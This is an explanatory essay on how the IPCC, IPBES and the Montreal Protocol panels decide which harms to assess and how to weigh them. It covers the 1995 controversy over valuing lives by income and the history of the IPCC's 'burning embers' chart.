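# How international science panels decide which harms count: climate, biodiversity, ozone and AI

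## What these panels are and where they choose among harms

An assessment body is a standing panel that reviews published research for governments and does no new research. Governments turn to one when a danger crosses borders and has been the subject of many thousands of studies. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) covers biodiversity and ecosystems, and three smaller panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the past few years, governments have also set up two similar efforts on artificial intelligence, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

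These panels all face more harms than they can report, so someone has to decide which ones to cover, what unit to measure them in, which to put first and whose evidence to accept. Scientists and governments have argued over those decisions since at least the 1990s.

### The climate, biodiversity and ozone panels

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC (2026), it has 195 member states and publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Member governments, meeting as "the Panel", decide which reports to commission. Unpaid scientists write the reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC appointed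 664 authors from more than 100 countries in August 2025. Governments "accept" the long chapters as a balanced whole without debating the text, but they "approve" the short summary for policymakers in a meeting where delegates and authors agree on each line. IPCC (2013) procedures require the cover of an accepted report to carry the words "but not approved in detail".

Governments founded IPBES in Panama City in April 2012, and any UN member state may join. Under its founding text, IPBES (2012), a Plenary of all the members makes the decisions, a ten-person Bureau handles administration, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which began with five members from each of the UN's five regions, oversees the science. The expert panel chooses the authors. The Plenary accepts their chapters and approves the summary line by line, as in the IPCC. IPBES also has a duty to "recognize and respect" the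 contribution of indigenous and local knowledge, which the IPCC's governing principles do not include. The Plenary's latest assessment, from February 2026, covers how businesses depend on nature and affect it (IISD, *IPBES Launches Business and Biodiversity Assessment*).

The ozone panels are older than IPBES and draw less attention. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to use expert advice to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, and the parties convened the first panels at the end of the 1980s. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel on what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel on substitutes for the controlled chemicals. Experts, some from industries that use the chemicals, write the reports, and governments receive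 them without negotiating the text line by line.

IPCC and IPBES authors may inform policy but not prescribe it. IPBES must supply information that is "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", and the IPCC's reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". Authors may report what a sea wall would cost and how many homes it would protect, and they may compare it with moving the homes inland, but they may not tell a government to build it. In a June 2026 speech, IPCC chair Jim Skea contrasted this with his time leading a Scottish commission on the move away from fossil fuels. He called the commission "unashamedly policy prescriptive" and said he had found the role "liberating". In a chapter of *Processes* (2022), De Pryck and Hulme's collection on how the IPCC works, Martin Mahony argues that the line between policy-relevant and policy-prescriptive has no universal definition, and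 that authors, reviewers and governments renegotiate it from one report to the next.

### Why agreed facts do not settle the choice

Suppose a panel's scientists agree on every number about two harms (the numbers here are invented). Heatwaves will kill 2,000 people a year for the next ten years, nearly all of them elderly residents of cities in one rich country. There is also a 5 per cent chance that an ice sheet will collapse and that floods will kill a million people on poor river deltas about two hundred years from now. Which harm should the summary put first?

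Counting expected deaths gives 20,000 for the heatwaves and 50,000 for the ice sheet (5 per cent of a million), so the ice sheet ranks first. Many economists count a future loss for less than a present one. If the panel discounts deaths by only 1 per cent a year, the 50,000 falls to about 6,800, and the heatwaves rank first by almost three to one. A government that worries chiefly about the worst that could happen will put the ice sheet first whatever the discount rate. A government that thinks delta farmers have a special claim because they did little to cause the problem may do the same. Another will object to opening a report with an event that has a 95 per cent chance of never happening. The panel could not decide which of these rules to use by doing more research on heat or ice.

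The panels usually defend their approach by saying that authors report harms and governments weigh them. This defence is reasonable up to a point, and it favours listing harms side by side without adding them up. But governments can only weigh what reaches them. If the authors have already converted deaths into dollars, or if nobody commissioned a chapter on deltas, part of the weighing has been done before delegates read the report.

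### Five points where harms get in or drop out

The IPCC's second working group is partway through producing its next report on impacts and adaptation, and the steps in that process show where choices among harms are made.

Work began with scoping, the stage that fixes a report's questions and chapter outline. Governments, observer organisations and IPCC officers nominate people for a scoping meeting, the working group's elected officers choose among them, and the meeting drafts an outline for the Panel to agree. The Panel agreed this one in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. For the first time it includes a chapter on responses to "losses and damages", the harm that climate change does despite efforts to adapt, and another on finance. A finished report's subject matter must conform to the work plan that governments approved, so some governments argue over the outline's vocabulary. According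 to De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, oil-producing countries have opposed the term "fossil fuel", but authors keep much leeway within each topic. Scoping can also move a subject out of the main assessment. Governments commissioned one special report for this cycle, on cities, which the IPCC (2025) has scheduled for March 2027.

The working group's officers then choose authors from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and may add others known for their publications. They must aim for a range of views, a gender balance, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and at least one author, normally two or more, from developing countries. IPBES has a stricter rule on who may propose names. Under procedures it adopted in 2015, scientific organisations, research centres and experts on indigenous knowledge may supply no more than 20 per cent of the chosen experts, and governments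 nominate the rest. The authors then decide which evidence to admit. IPCC teams give priority to peer-reviewed work, generally may not treat newspapers as valid scientific sources and may not use blogs at all, so a harm reported only in the press so far has to wait until a researcher writes it up. IPBES authors may use unpublished indigenous and local knowledge if they justify including it and make it available to reviewers.

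The authors then need a unit or a category. Skea pointed out in another June 2026 speech that people who work on mitigation share one measure, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that adaptation has nothing like it. An author who wants to compare a flooded village with a failed harvest must choose between deaths, dollars, days of hunger or some other measure, and the choice affects whose harms rank higher. The choice of category also affects which harms count. The founders of IPBES drafted a definition of "ecosystem services" as the benefits people obtain from ecosystems, a category that clearly includes the pollination of an orchard but has no place for a mosquito that carries malaria.

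Confidence language is the fourth filter. The term covers the fixed expressions, such as "likely" or "medium confidence", that tell readers how strong a finding is. The IPCC's version comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the authors of the sixth assessment used it too. It has two scales. On one, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and from those ratings they judge their confidence in a finding, in five steps from "very low" to "very high". These steps carry no probabilities. On the other scale each term stands for a band of probability:

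| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. If they cannot estimate a probability, they give a level of confidence. If they understand the process too poorly for that, they describe only the evidence and the agreement.

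These rules affect which harms a reader sees. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence findings for areas of major concern and to explain why they present them. A grave but poorly understood harm therefore needs a justification that a moderate, well-studied one does not. The sixth assessment does include a low-confidence finding on how much thawing permafrost will add to warming through the carbon cycle. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution, because improbable outcomes can do great damage, and warn that a finding designed to avoid false alarms will emphasise different information from one designed to avoid missing dangers.

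Jessica O'Reilly, writing in De Pryck and Hulme, argues that because key findings must carry one of the IPCC's standard terms for confidence or likelihood, knowledge that can't be rated this way seldom counts as key. This includes small anthropological studies and much indigenous knowledge. People who have held IPCC posts reply that a common vocabulary lets governments read all three working groups in the same way. That benefit depends on authors using the terms consistently. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, Janzwood notes that critics found inconsistent use in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. IPBES has its own version, with a likelihood scale and, in its guide for authors, a simpler four-box grid for confidence.

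The last and deepest cuts come in the summary for policymakers. For the synthesis report that closes each cycle, the procedures allow a summary of five to ten pages. It condenses a text of 30 to 50 pages, which itself condenses the three working groups' volumes. Experts review the first draft of the full report, and governments and experts then review the second draft together with a draft of the summary. After one more round of written government comments, delegates go through the summary line by line, and they can remove a harm that survived every earlier stage. A paragraph on climate justice in the 2014 synthesis report was nearly lost this way. Governments' choices can also change the underlying chapters, since after acceptance authors may alter them only to make minor edits or to bring them into line with the summary. The impacts report has yet to reach this stage. Its expert review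 was due to open in early October 2026, and governments ended their March 2026 meeting in Bangkok without agreeing on a timetable for the seventh assessment.

### The written rules on disagreement

Paragraph 10 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) requires governments to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" when they take decisions or endorse reports. If they judge consensus impossible on a procedural question, they decide it under the general regulations of the WMO. If they judge it impossible on a report, they must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Differences over science, technology or economics go in the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the session, which serves as the minutes. In 2018, the United States joined in approving the summary of a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had the IPCC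 record in the minutes that its approval did not amount to endorsing every finding.

Under the IPCC's procedures for preparing reports, authors should identify rival views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. Lead authors must also record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" but are scientifically or technically valid. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not be its authors and who must ensure that any significant scientific differences remaining at the end appear in an annex. In technical papers, which are shorter documents that draw on finished assessments, the IPCC's officers can put a differing view in a footnote. If an independent committee cannot get the parties to agree in a dispute over an alleged mistake, the chair signs a "Contested Erratum" form and the IPCC posts it online.

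Dissenters have several formal ways to record their disagreement, but few use them. Mike Hulme, in another chapter of De Pryck and Hulme, writes that governments and authors rarely use the option of a formal minority report on a summary. De Pryck observes that delegates dislike being named in the summary and usually ask for their objections to go in the minutes instead. The wording of the rules partly explains this. The lead authors who hold the consensus view also judge whether the opposing view is "valid", and the review editors are the main check on them. Governments record an objection only on request. Many doubts also never reach the stage where these rules apply. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups drift towards a shared view and grow overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts, but chapter teams can ignore this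 advice.

Hulme would go further and have the IPCC solicit minority reports, votes and structured surveys of experts, because he thinks treating dissent visibly and fairly adds to a panel's authority. The opposing view goes back to the first assessment. In its 1990 foreword, John Houghton, who led the physical science group, acknowledged a minority of opinions that "we have not been able to accommodate", and based the report's authority on the high degree of consensus among everyone else. On that view, opponents of climate policy could quote a printed dissent. The worry is reasonable, but it is weaker when experts disagree about which harms to count, since differences in how they weigh lives or centuries don't discredit the measurements.

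Rule 36 of IPBES's *Rules of procedure for the Plenary of the Platform*, as first adopted in 2013, repeats almost word for word the IPCC's provisions on explaining differing views, recording them on request and dividing them between the document and the session report. IPBES authors must also discuss what "minority opinions" imply for decisions, a phrase that the IPCC's procedures do not use. The larger difference is that IPBES members decide matters of substance by consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote only for procedure. The 2015 procedures apply the consensus rule to accepting chapters and approving summaries. The chair rules on whether a matter is procedural, and a majority can overturn the ruling.

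Read literally, the IPBES rules let one government block a sentence, while paragraph 10 of the IPCC's principles leaves room to approve a report over a recorded objection. The difference is smaller in practice, because IPCC delegates also keep negotiating until nobody asks for the floor. IPCC governments are supposed to review their principles at least every five years, and at Bangkok the IPCC postponed the current review to later sessions. At IPBES, only member states can join or block a consensus. Observers, who include organisations of indigenous peoples and local communities, may take part in the Plenary at the chair's invitation.

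## The price of a life in the IPCC's 1995 report

In 1995 the IPCC had to decide whether a death in a poor country should add as much to the estimated cost of climate change as a death in a rich one. Its third working group, which then covered economics, was finishing its part of the second assessment report. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, was the lead author of a chapter on "social costs", the damage that greenhouse gases do to everyone. His co-authors included Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and R. K. Pachauri, who later chaired the IPCC. They put the harm from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of the world's yearly output. That total included deaths, and each death in a poor country added much less to it than a death in a rich one.

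Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the values ranged from $1.5 million for a person in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, gave figures in pounds from the unpublished drafts: £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries. The chapter relied largely on earlier research by Fankhauser and Tol, two of its own authors. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, reported that Fankhauser had used $1.5 million for rich countries and a world average of $350,000, and that Tol had used $3 million for rich countries. Aubrey Meyer and Tony Cooper belonged to the Global Commons Institute, a London campaign group that led the opposition to the chapter.

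### From a small risk to a price

Economists value lives by asking what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, not what they would pay to escape certain death. *The Use of Average Damages*, in the IPCC's 2001 report, gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay $10 for a measure that cuts the risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million, and the measure would on average save one of them, though nobody knows which. The value of a statistical life is what each person would pay divided by the cut in risk, here $10 ÷ 0.00001, or $1 million.

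Poorer people have less to pay with, so the same question gets a smaller answer from them. Researchers had done most of their studies in rich countries and had to extrapolate to the rest. The simplest way is to assume that the value rises in proportion to income:

value in poor region = value in rich region × (income in poor region ÷ income in rich region)

If people earn $30,000 a year in a rich region and $2,000 in a poor one, and a statistical life is valued at $1.5 million in the rich region, the formula gives $100,000 in the poor one. This is the same fifteen-to-one ratio as in the drafts. Only the incomes in this example are invented.

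Suppose that each year climate change causes storms that destroy $2 billion of property in the rich region, heat that kills 1,000 people there, and floods that kill 10,000 people in the poor region. The rich region has one billion people and the poor region four billion, so across both regions the average income is $7,600 and the average value of a statistical life is $380,000.

| Rule | Storm damage, rich region | 1,000 heat deaths, rich region | 10,000 flood deaths, poor region |
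|---|---|---|---|
| Life values scaled by income | $2.0bn | $1.5bn | $1.0bn |
| Global average for every life ($380,000) | $2.0bn | $0.38bn | $3.8bn |
| Rich-region value for every life ($1.5m) | $2.0bn | $1.5bn | $15bn |
| Equity weights (elasticity of one) | $0.51bn | $0.38bn | $3.8bn |

The floods kill ten times as many people as the heat and rank first under every rule except income scaling, which puts them last.

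Equity weighting starts from the idea that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The analyst keeps the income-scaled values but multiplies each region's losses by a weight:

weight = (average income ÷ region's income) ^ elasticity

The elasticity sets how quickly a dollar loses importance as people get richer. At an elasticity of one, the weight is 3.8 for the poor region and about 0.25 for the rich one. A death in the poor region then counts for $100,000 × 3.8 and one in the rich region for $1.5 million × 0.25, or about $380,000 each. The IPCC's 2001 report makes the general point that using one average value for all lives amounts to weighting by income with an elasticity of one. Equity weights also shrink the storm damage, because they apply to property as well as to lives. At an elasticity of two, a death in the poor region would count fifteen times as much as one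 in the rich region. An elasticity of zero leaves the income-scaled figures unchanged, so an analyst who adds up dollars without weights has also chosen a weight, the same for every dollar.

### Deadlock in Geneva

The Global Commons Institute (GCI) collected signatures for a protest letter and lobbied developing countries' delegations. On 24 March 1995, shortly before the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts in other governments. His letter appears in *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). Nath called the chapter's cost-benefit procedures "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the value of people's lives should depend on their incomes. He argued that developing countries had not caused the problem, yet the economists treated the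 rich countries' past emissions as no longer relevant. He wanted the whole approach "purged from the process".

The working group met in Geneva on 24–28 July to approve its summary for policymakers. The India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995) reported that the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors. Cuba rejected the text outright and Brazil lodged a formal protest. The valuations also mattered for policy. Some estimates put the cost of cutting emissions above 2 per cent of world output, so a damage figure of 1.5 to 2 per cent could suggest that doing nothing was cheaper. Meyer said that by putting so low a value on most of the world's people, the calculations seemed to "endorse the economics of genocide". Michael Grubb, who ran the energy and environment programme at Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute,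 told Lean that the damage figure was "ridiculously definite" and that the true cost might lie anywhere from almost nothing to 25 per cent of world output.

David Pearce refused to change the chapter. He told *New Scientist* that he had "no intention of apologising" and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He suggested that the IPCC could drop the chapter. The IPCC's rules required the summary to reflect the authors' text, but the authors would not change it and the governments would not endorse it.

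Governments approved a summary later that year, after a special session in Montreal, and parts of it read like a rebuttal of the chapter. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* records "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. It warns that valuing every life at the rich-country level would raise the damage estimates "several times". Delegates and authors also agreed that the total, now "a few per cent of world GDP", left out large-scale catastrophes such as major changes in ocean circulation. They agreed too that the range of published estimates should not be read as a confidence interval.

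The chapter kept its approach. Costanza (1997), an ecological economist who reviewed the published volume, still found income-based life values in it, along with damages of 1 to 2 per cent of output for developed countries. A later blog post, Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, says the authors redid the analysis, which does not fit what Costanza read. So the IPCC published the numbers and, in the summary, told governments to distrust them. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, sees the approval session as where developing countries can contest a framing produced by richer countries' scientific dominance. The 1995 meeting fits her account fairly well, although Pachauri, one of the chapter's authors, directed an Indian research institute.

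### What people would pay, and what they are owed

The economists' main defence was that a value of $100,000 measures how much people on low incomes would give up for a little more safety, not their worth as human beings. Using this value also helps a poor government spend its own money well. Suppose a sea wall would save one life for $1 million, and clinics would save ten for the same sum. If the government values a life at $1.5 million because Americans would, the wall passes a cost-benefit test on its own, and the government may build it before the clinics. At $100,000 a life, the wall fails and the clinics just pass.

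They also cited the IPCC's remit. Tol said that the panel's task was to review the literature and that "the literature is largely silent" on the alternatives. David Pearce accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked for one and that there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the higher level. He added that averaging would hardly change the overall conclusions. That is true if climate change kills the same share of people in rich and poor regions, but in the invented example the floods and heat kill two and a half times as large a share of people in the poor region, and averaging raises the total value of the deaths from $2.5 billion to about $4.2 billion.

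The critics' best reply, in my reading of the dispute's logic, concerns who does the harm.

A person's willingness to pay is a sensible guide when that person bears both the cost and the risk. With climate change, the emitters were mostly in rich countries and many of the victims would be in poor ones. Meyer and Cooper argued that the valuation should instead use the compensation people would accept for a loss that others impose on them. Income does not limit that amount, which is usually far higher than what people would pay to avoid the loss. They also called it unethical to differentiate by nationality, whatever the method, and said that a theory that leads to unequal values for lives is the wrong one to use.

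Meyer had a narrower objection that the economists found harder to answer on their own terms. The IPCC's emissions projections assumed that poor countries would grow richer, but the life values assumed that they would stay poor, even though willingness to pay rises with income.

Meyer and Cooper also found a clear error. The economists had converted damages in poor countries at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower local prices, but had then divided them by national output at market exchange rates. This put China's damage of $16.7 billion at 4.7 per cent of output, when the consistent figure was 0.7 per cent. Tol conceded a "slip in the literature" but said that the IPCC could not correct the literature. The correction does not straightforwardly help the critics, because Fankhauser's figures, when converted consistently, show poor countries losing 0.9 per cent of output and rich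 ones 1.6 per cent. Yet the approved summary describes damage as generally a much larger share of output in developing countries, a claim that rested at least partly on the error.

Their own recalculation ended at 53 per cent of world output, with a range of 12 to 131 per cent. Most of that did not come from equal life values:

| Step (central estimates, cumulative) | World damage, 1988 dollars | Share of world output |
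|---|---|---|
| Fankhauser's estimate | $270bn | 1.3% |
| Add climate feedbacks and cuts in sulphur pollution | $485bn | 2.3% |
| Value every life at the rich-country level | $838bn | 4.0% |
| Value all other damage at rich-country prices | $1,542bn | 7% |
| Add malnutrition, malaria and migration | $11,217bn | 53% |

Valuing all lives equally more than tripled the damage in developing countries, from $160 billion to $514 billion, but not quite doubled the world total, well short of the "several times" in the summary. In the last step, Meyer and Cooper assumed five million extra deaths a year from malnutrition, half of what another study had forecast. At $1.5 million each, those deaths alone come to $7.5 trillion, so the choice of which deaths to count changed the total far more than the value placed on each one.

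Chapter authors Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce replied in a 1998 journal article, *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation*. They examined equity weights, uniform values and compensation as a basis for valuation, and found the damage estimates "quite sensitive" to these choices. This concedes a good deal to the critics, since a reader of the 1.5 to 2 per cent figure could not have seen how much it depended on those choices.

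### Damage totals since 1995

The IPCC's 2001 report moved towards the critics' position on valuing lives. It noted that many analysts found it unacceptable to use different values for a policy that the whole international community must decide, and it described an average of about $1 million for everyone. It left room for national governments to use their own values at home. This division is sensible because the economists' clinic argument applies to a government spending its own money, while the critics' argument applies to harm across borders. IPCC (2007) went further and described the 2001 text as having recommended uniform weights "to treat all human beings as equal". The section on average damages is more tentative, saying only that averaging "may be a way" to reflect the equal value of lives.

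The IPCC continued to publish money values for deaths after 1995. The health chapter of IPCC (2007) gave a range of $6 billion to $88 billion, in 1990 dollars, for the worldwide value of lives lost to climate change, and cautioned that the methods had several shortcomings. The IPCC also kept surveying estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. The 1995 summary gave published estimates of $5 to $125 per tonne of carbon without endorsing any of them. The later estimates it cited in 2007 were no closer together. One British review proposed a central value of $105, while David Pearce, using a 3 per cent discount rate, arrived at $4 to $9.

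The IPCC became more cautious about estimating the total damage from climate change. In 2001 it began to report five "reasons for concern" side by side without adding them up. In 2014 it estimated that about 2 °C of further warming would reduce income by 0.2 to 2 per cent, but warned that the estimates were incomplete and that the real loss would more likely than not be larger. In 2022 it declined to give a range because the estimates varied too widely and their methods were not comparable.

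Income-scaled values of life are still used outside the IPCC. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon at about $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, roughly $700 per tonne of carbon. It started from an American value of about $10 million per statistical life and scaled it to other countries in proportion to income, so a country with a tenth of American income got about $1 million. The agency let each country's value rise as its income grows, which addresses Meyer's complaint about frozen incomes, but it added up the damages without equity weights. Germany's environment agency applies equity weights in the carbon costs it recommends for official use.

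## The "burning embers" chart: reporting climate harms side by side

The five reasons for concern that the IPCC introduced in 2001 grew out of Article 2 of the 1992 UN climate convention, which commits governments to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" but does not define "dangerous". In a chapter of the 2001 impacts report, *Vulnerability to Climate Change and Reasons for Concern*, Smith, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2001) took up the question but declined to answer it. They argued that danger depends on how bad an effect is and on how unacceptable people find it, and that the second part is a value judgement. They plotted each of five kinds of harm against the rise in global average temperature, and said they saw no credible way to merge the five into one.

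The team's lead authors included Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, two of the economists in the 1995 row over putting money values on deaths. The kind of worldwide damage total they had calculated then was now one of five reasons for concern.

### Whose losses each column covers

The chart has a column for each reason for concern. The first, risks to unique and threatened systems, covers things that exist in few places and cannot be replaced, such as coral reefs, tropical glaciers and mangroves. It also includes small island states and indigenous communities. The second covers extreme weather, which harms people who live in the path of heatwaves, floods, droughts and storms.

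The third column, the distribution of impacts, covers who loses more than others. In 2001 the IPCC had high confidence that developing countries were more vulnerable, and medium confidence that even slight warming would hurt markets in many poor countries while helping them in many rich ones. The fourth, aggregate impacts, totals the effects on everyone, mostly in money. The fifth covers large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. These effects may come decades or millennia after their cause, so many of the people who would bear the losses have not been born.

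The same warming can look quite different in two columns. For a rise of up to about 2 °C above the 1990 level, the authors expected market effects of plus or minus a few per cent of world output, but most people in the world to be worse off. Both can be true, because large gains in rich economies offset the losses of many poorer people. Suppose that rising seas make an atoll state of 10,000 people uninhabitable. The loss hardly registers in the fourth column, because world output barely changes, but it is about as bad as a loss can be in the first.

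The columns share no unit of harm, but they all show harm against the same measure of its cause, global average temperature. The chart's creators chose this measure because most studies of impacts could be tied to it, and because it could be related to greenhouse gas concentrations better than the alternatives could. They acknowledged that it leaves some things out, since a region may get wetter or drier at the same global temperature, and 3 °C of warming in 50 years could do far more damage than 3 °C in 200.

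### How the authors placed the colours

Each column starts white and shades through yellow into red, which is how the chart got its nickname. The caption in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* defines white as neutral effects, or small harms or benefits. Yellow means harm to some systems, or low risks, and red means harm that is more widespread, greater, or both.

To place the colours, the team read the published studies for each column and judged the temperatures at which harm began and became widespread. They had few studies to work from. *Epistemic geographies of climate change* (Mahony, 2013), a doctoral thesis, draws on 13 interviews with scientists who worked on versions of the chart. One said of parts of the chart that the team had "no data points here at all". An economist on the team told Mahony that they had no algorithm, only evidence and value judgements. The team blurred the boundaries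 between colours on purpose, so that nobody could read the chart as showing a sudden change between 1.9 and 2.1 °C.

*The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) traces the design to a "traffic light" diagram from the early 1990s, which turned from green to amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2 °C. The IPCC team tried green but dropped it because people took it to mean "no risk". One draft had blue at the bottom of the aggregate column because some studies found that slight warming would bring net gains. The team removed the blue because other studies, including one by the economist William Nordhaus, found losses from the start. They ordered the columns partly by eye, so that the yellow would rise in a neat diagonal.

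Another economist remembered "heated debates" that ended with slightly more red than the team had agreed, because everyone was exhausted and thought that "nobody's going to take this seriously". Other interviewees thought the placements were extremely conservative. These memories date from a decade later and conflict, but on either account the result depended to some degree on who took part.

The text of the 2001 chapter gave confidence levels for its findings, such as medium confidence that slight warming would affect several unique systems. The coloured bars did not show confidence levels, so a stretch of red based on very few studies looked the same as one based on many.

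Government reviewers disagreed about the chart. A German reviewer complained that the colours started at too high a temperature, since corals were already bleaching and glaciers already retreating at current temperatures. An American reviewer called the evidence "very speculative". Governments still approved the chart for the 2001 summary for policymakers, and it became one of the best-known images in the climate debate.

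### Brussels, April 2007

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climate scientist, helped to lead the chapter on these questions in the IPCC's next assessment, the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). The chapter kept the five reasons, which the report calls "a viable framework", and updated them in words. Australia's reviewers suggested a new version of the chart too, but the chapter's authors replied that it would have to wait for the report's overall findings. Late in the process, a small group of American authors decided over dinner to draw one anyway. They had missed the chapter's deadline, so they offered the chart for the summary, which governments were to approve in Brussels.

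Mahony quotes an account of the meeting by reporters from IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. Germany, Austria and Spain had asked the meeting to consider how to present impacts, and a small group then looked at the new chart. Switzerland found it too vague, while Italy wanted to include it because policymakers already knew it from 2001. The United States asked for time and proposed putting it in the synthesis report later that year. Spain answered that the two documents had different readers. The next day the working group agreed to leave the chart out.

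Schneider reported that opponents called the chart "too much of a judgment". They could also point out that it was not in the underlying chapter, which the summary is supposed to condense. Delegates had four days for the whole text, which left little time to work through either point. According to Mahony and Hulme, some of the working group's own leaders also disliked the framing.

The complaint about judgement had been made before. The US government had supplied 39 per cent of the 274 government comments on the draft chapter, and one of them said that it strayed "too far from the science into normative policy judgements". IISD recorded that in Brussels the United States and Saudi Arabia pressed to delete a sentence linking the chapter's findings to "dangerous" interference. The final text dropped the reference to the convention. A government with no interest in oil can also defend this position,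 because IPCC authors may not prescribe policy. Most readers take red to mean stop, so a bar that turns red at 2 °C suggests a limit even if the caption says otherwise.

Schneider answered that the 2001 chart had also been a judgement and that governments had approved it, so "their logic was faulty". This answers the first objection well but doesn't address the missing chapter figure. He named the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents, and said they had accepted the text but refused the figure. That list comes from the chart's supporters. In the IISD passage that Mahony quotes, the delegations with doubts are the United States and Switzerland. Schneider also acknowledged that some scientists from other countries found the colours too subjective.

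Mahony does not think fossil-fuel interests explain the whole episode. He argues that American officials expect a risk assessment to rest on numbers and to leave value judgements for later, while German officials are more willing to act on early warning signs. His explanation fits the review comments well, but it is harder to test for China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, whose reasoning he documents much less.

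The five reasons themselves were nearly cut that November, when governments met in Valencia to approve the synthesis report. Third World Network's *The IPCC Synthesis Report and the Valencia Meeting* (2007), an account by a Malaysia-based campaign group, says that the United States proposed deleting the section containing them. Several authors gave a lunchtime presentation on the science, a contact group negotiated for days, and the section stayed in with amendments, but without the chart.

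The chart then went to *Nature* and *Science*, where reviewers also criticised its "subjective nature" and asked for a clearer trail from the evidence to the colours. Scientists outside the Brussels meeting therefore shared at least part of the objection. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the chart in *Assessing dangerous climate change* (Smith, Schneider and colleagues, 2009). The paper does not mention the Brussels meeting. It does say that the judgements behind the colours had been through three rounds of IPCC review and that governments had approved them in the two 2007 summaries, though governments had approved only the wording, not the colours.

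The new version kept the 2001 colours and temperature scale. In every column red now began at a lower temperature:

| Column | Red begins, 2001 chart | Red begins, 2009 chart |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 1–2 °C | Just above 0 °C |
| Extreme weather events | 1–2 °C | Just below 1 °C |
| Distribution of impacts | 2–3 °C | 1–2 °C |
| Aggregate impacts | 2–3 °C | Just above 2 °C at most |
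| Large-scale singular events | Above 4–5 °C | About 2.5 °C |

These temperatures are above the 1990 level, and adding about 0.6 °C gives warming since pre-industrial times. Smith and colleagues attributed the changes to observed damage, better understanding of which groups were vulnerable, and signs that modest warming could commit the world to very large effects over centuries. They judged harms by six criteria, such as magnitude, timing and reversibility. They left out a seventh, the importance of the system at risk, because they thought only decision-makers could judge it.

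### One column from 2001 to 2022

The chart returned to the summary for policymakers in 2014, in a box headed "Human interference with the climate system". This time the underlying chapter also included a version, so delegates could not repeat the procedural objection. The colours had tighter definitions too: yellow now meant impacts that scientists could detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence, red meant severe and widespread impacts, and a new colour, purple, meant very high risk.

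Zommers, Marbaix, Fischlin and colleagues reviewed two decades of these charts in *Burning embers* (2020) and called for an explicit, systematic procedure for collecting experts' judgements. The sixth assessment used one. Authors began with the published evidence on each risk, then independently estimated the temperatures at which each colour change starts and ends, with a best estimate in between. They compared answers, discussed the differences and revised their figures until they agreed on a range. Then they gave each colour change its own confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues had recommended such private estimates in 2010.

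The column for unique and threatened systems shows how far the colours have moved. All the figures here are converted to warming above pre-industrial levels:

| Chart | Red | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.6–2.6 °C | Not used |
| 2014 | About 1.6 °C | About 2.6 °C |
| 2022 | About 1 °C | 1.5 °C (range 1.2–2.0 °C) |

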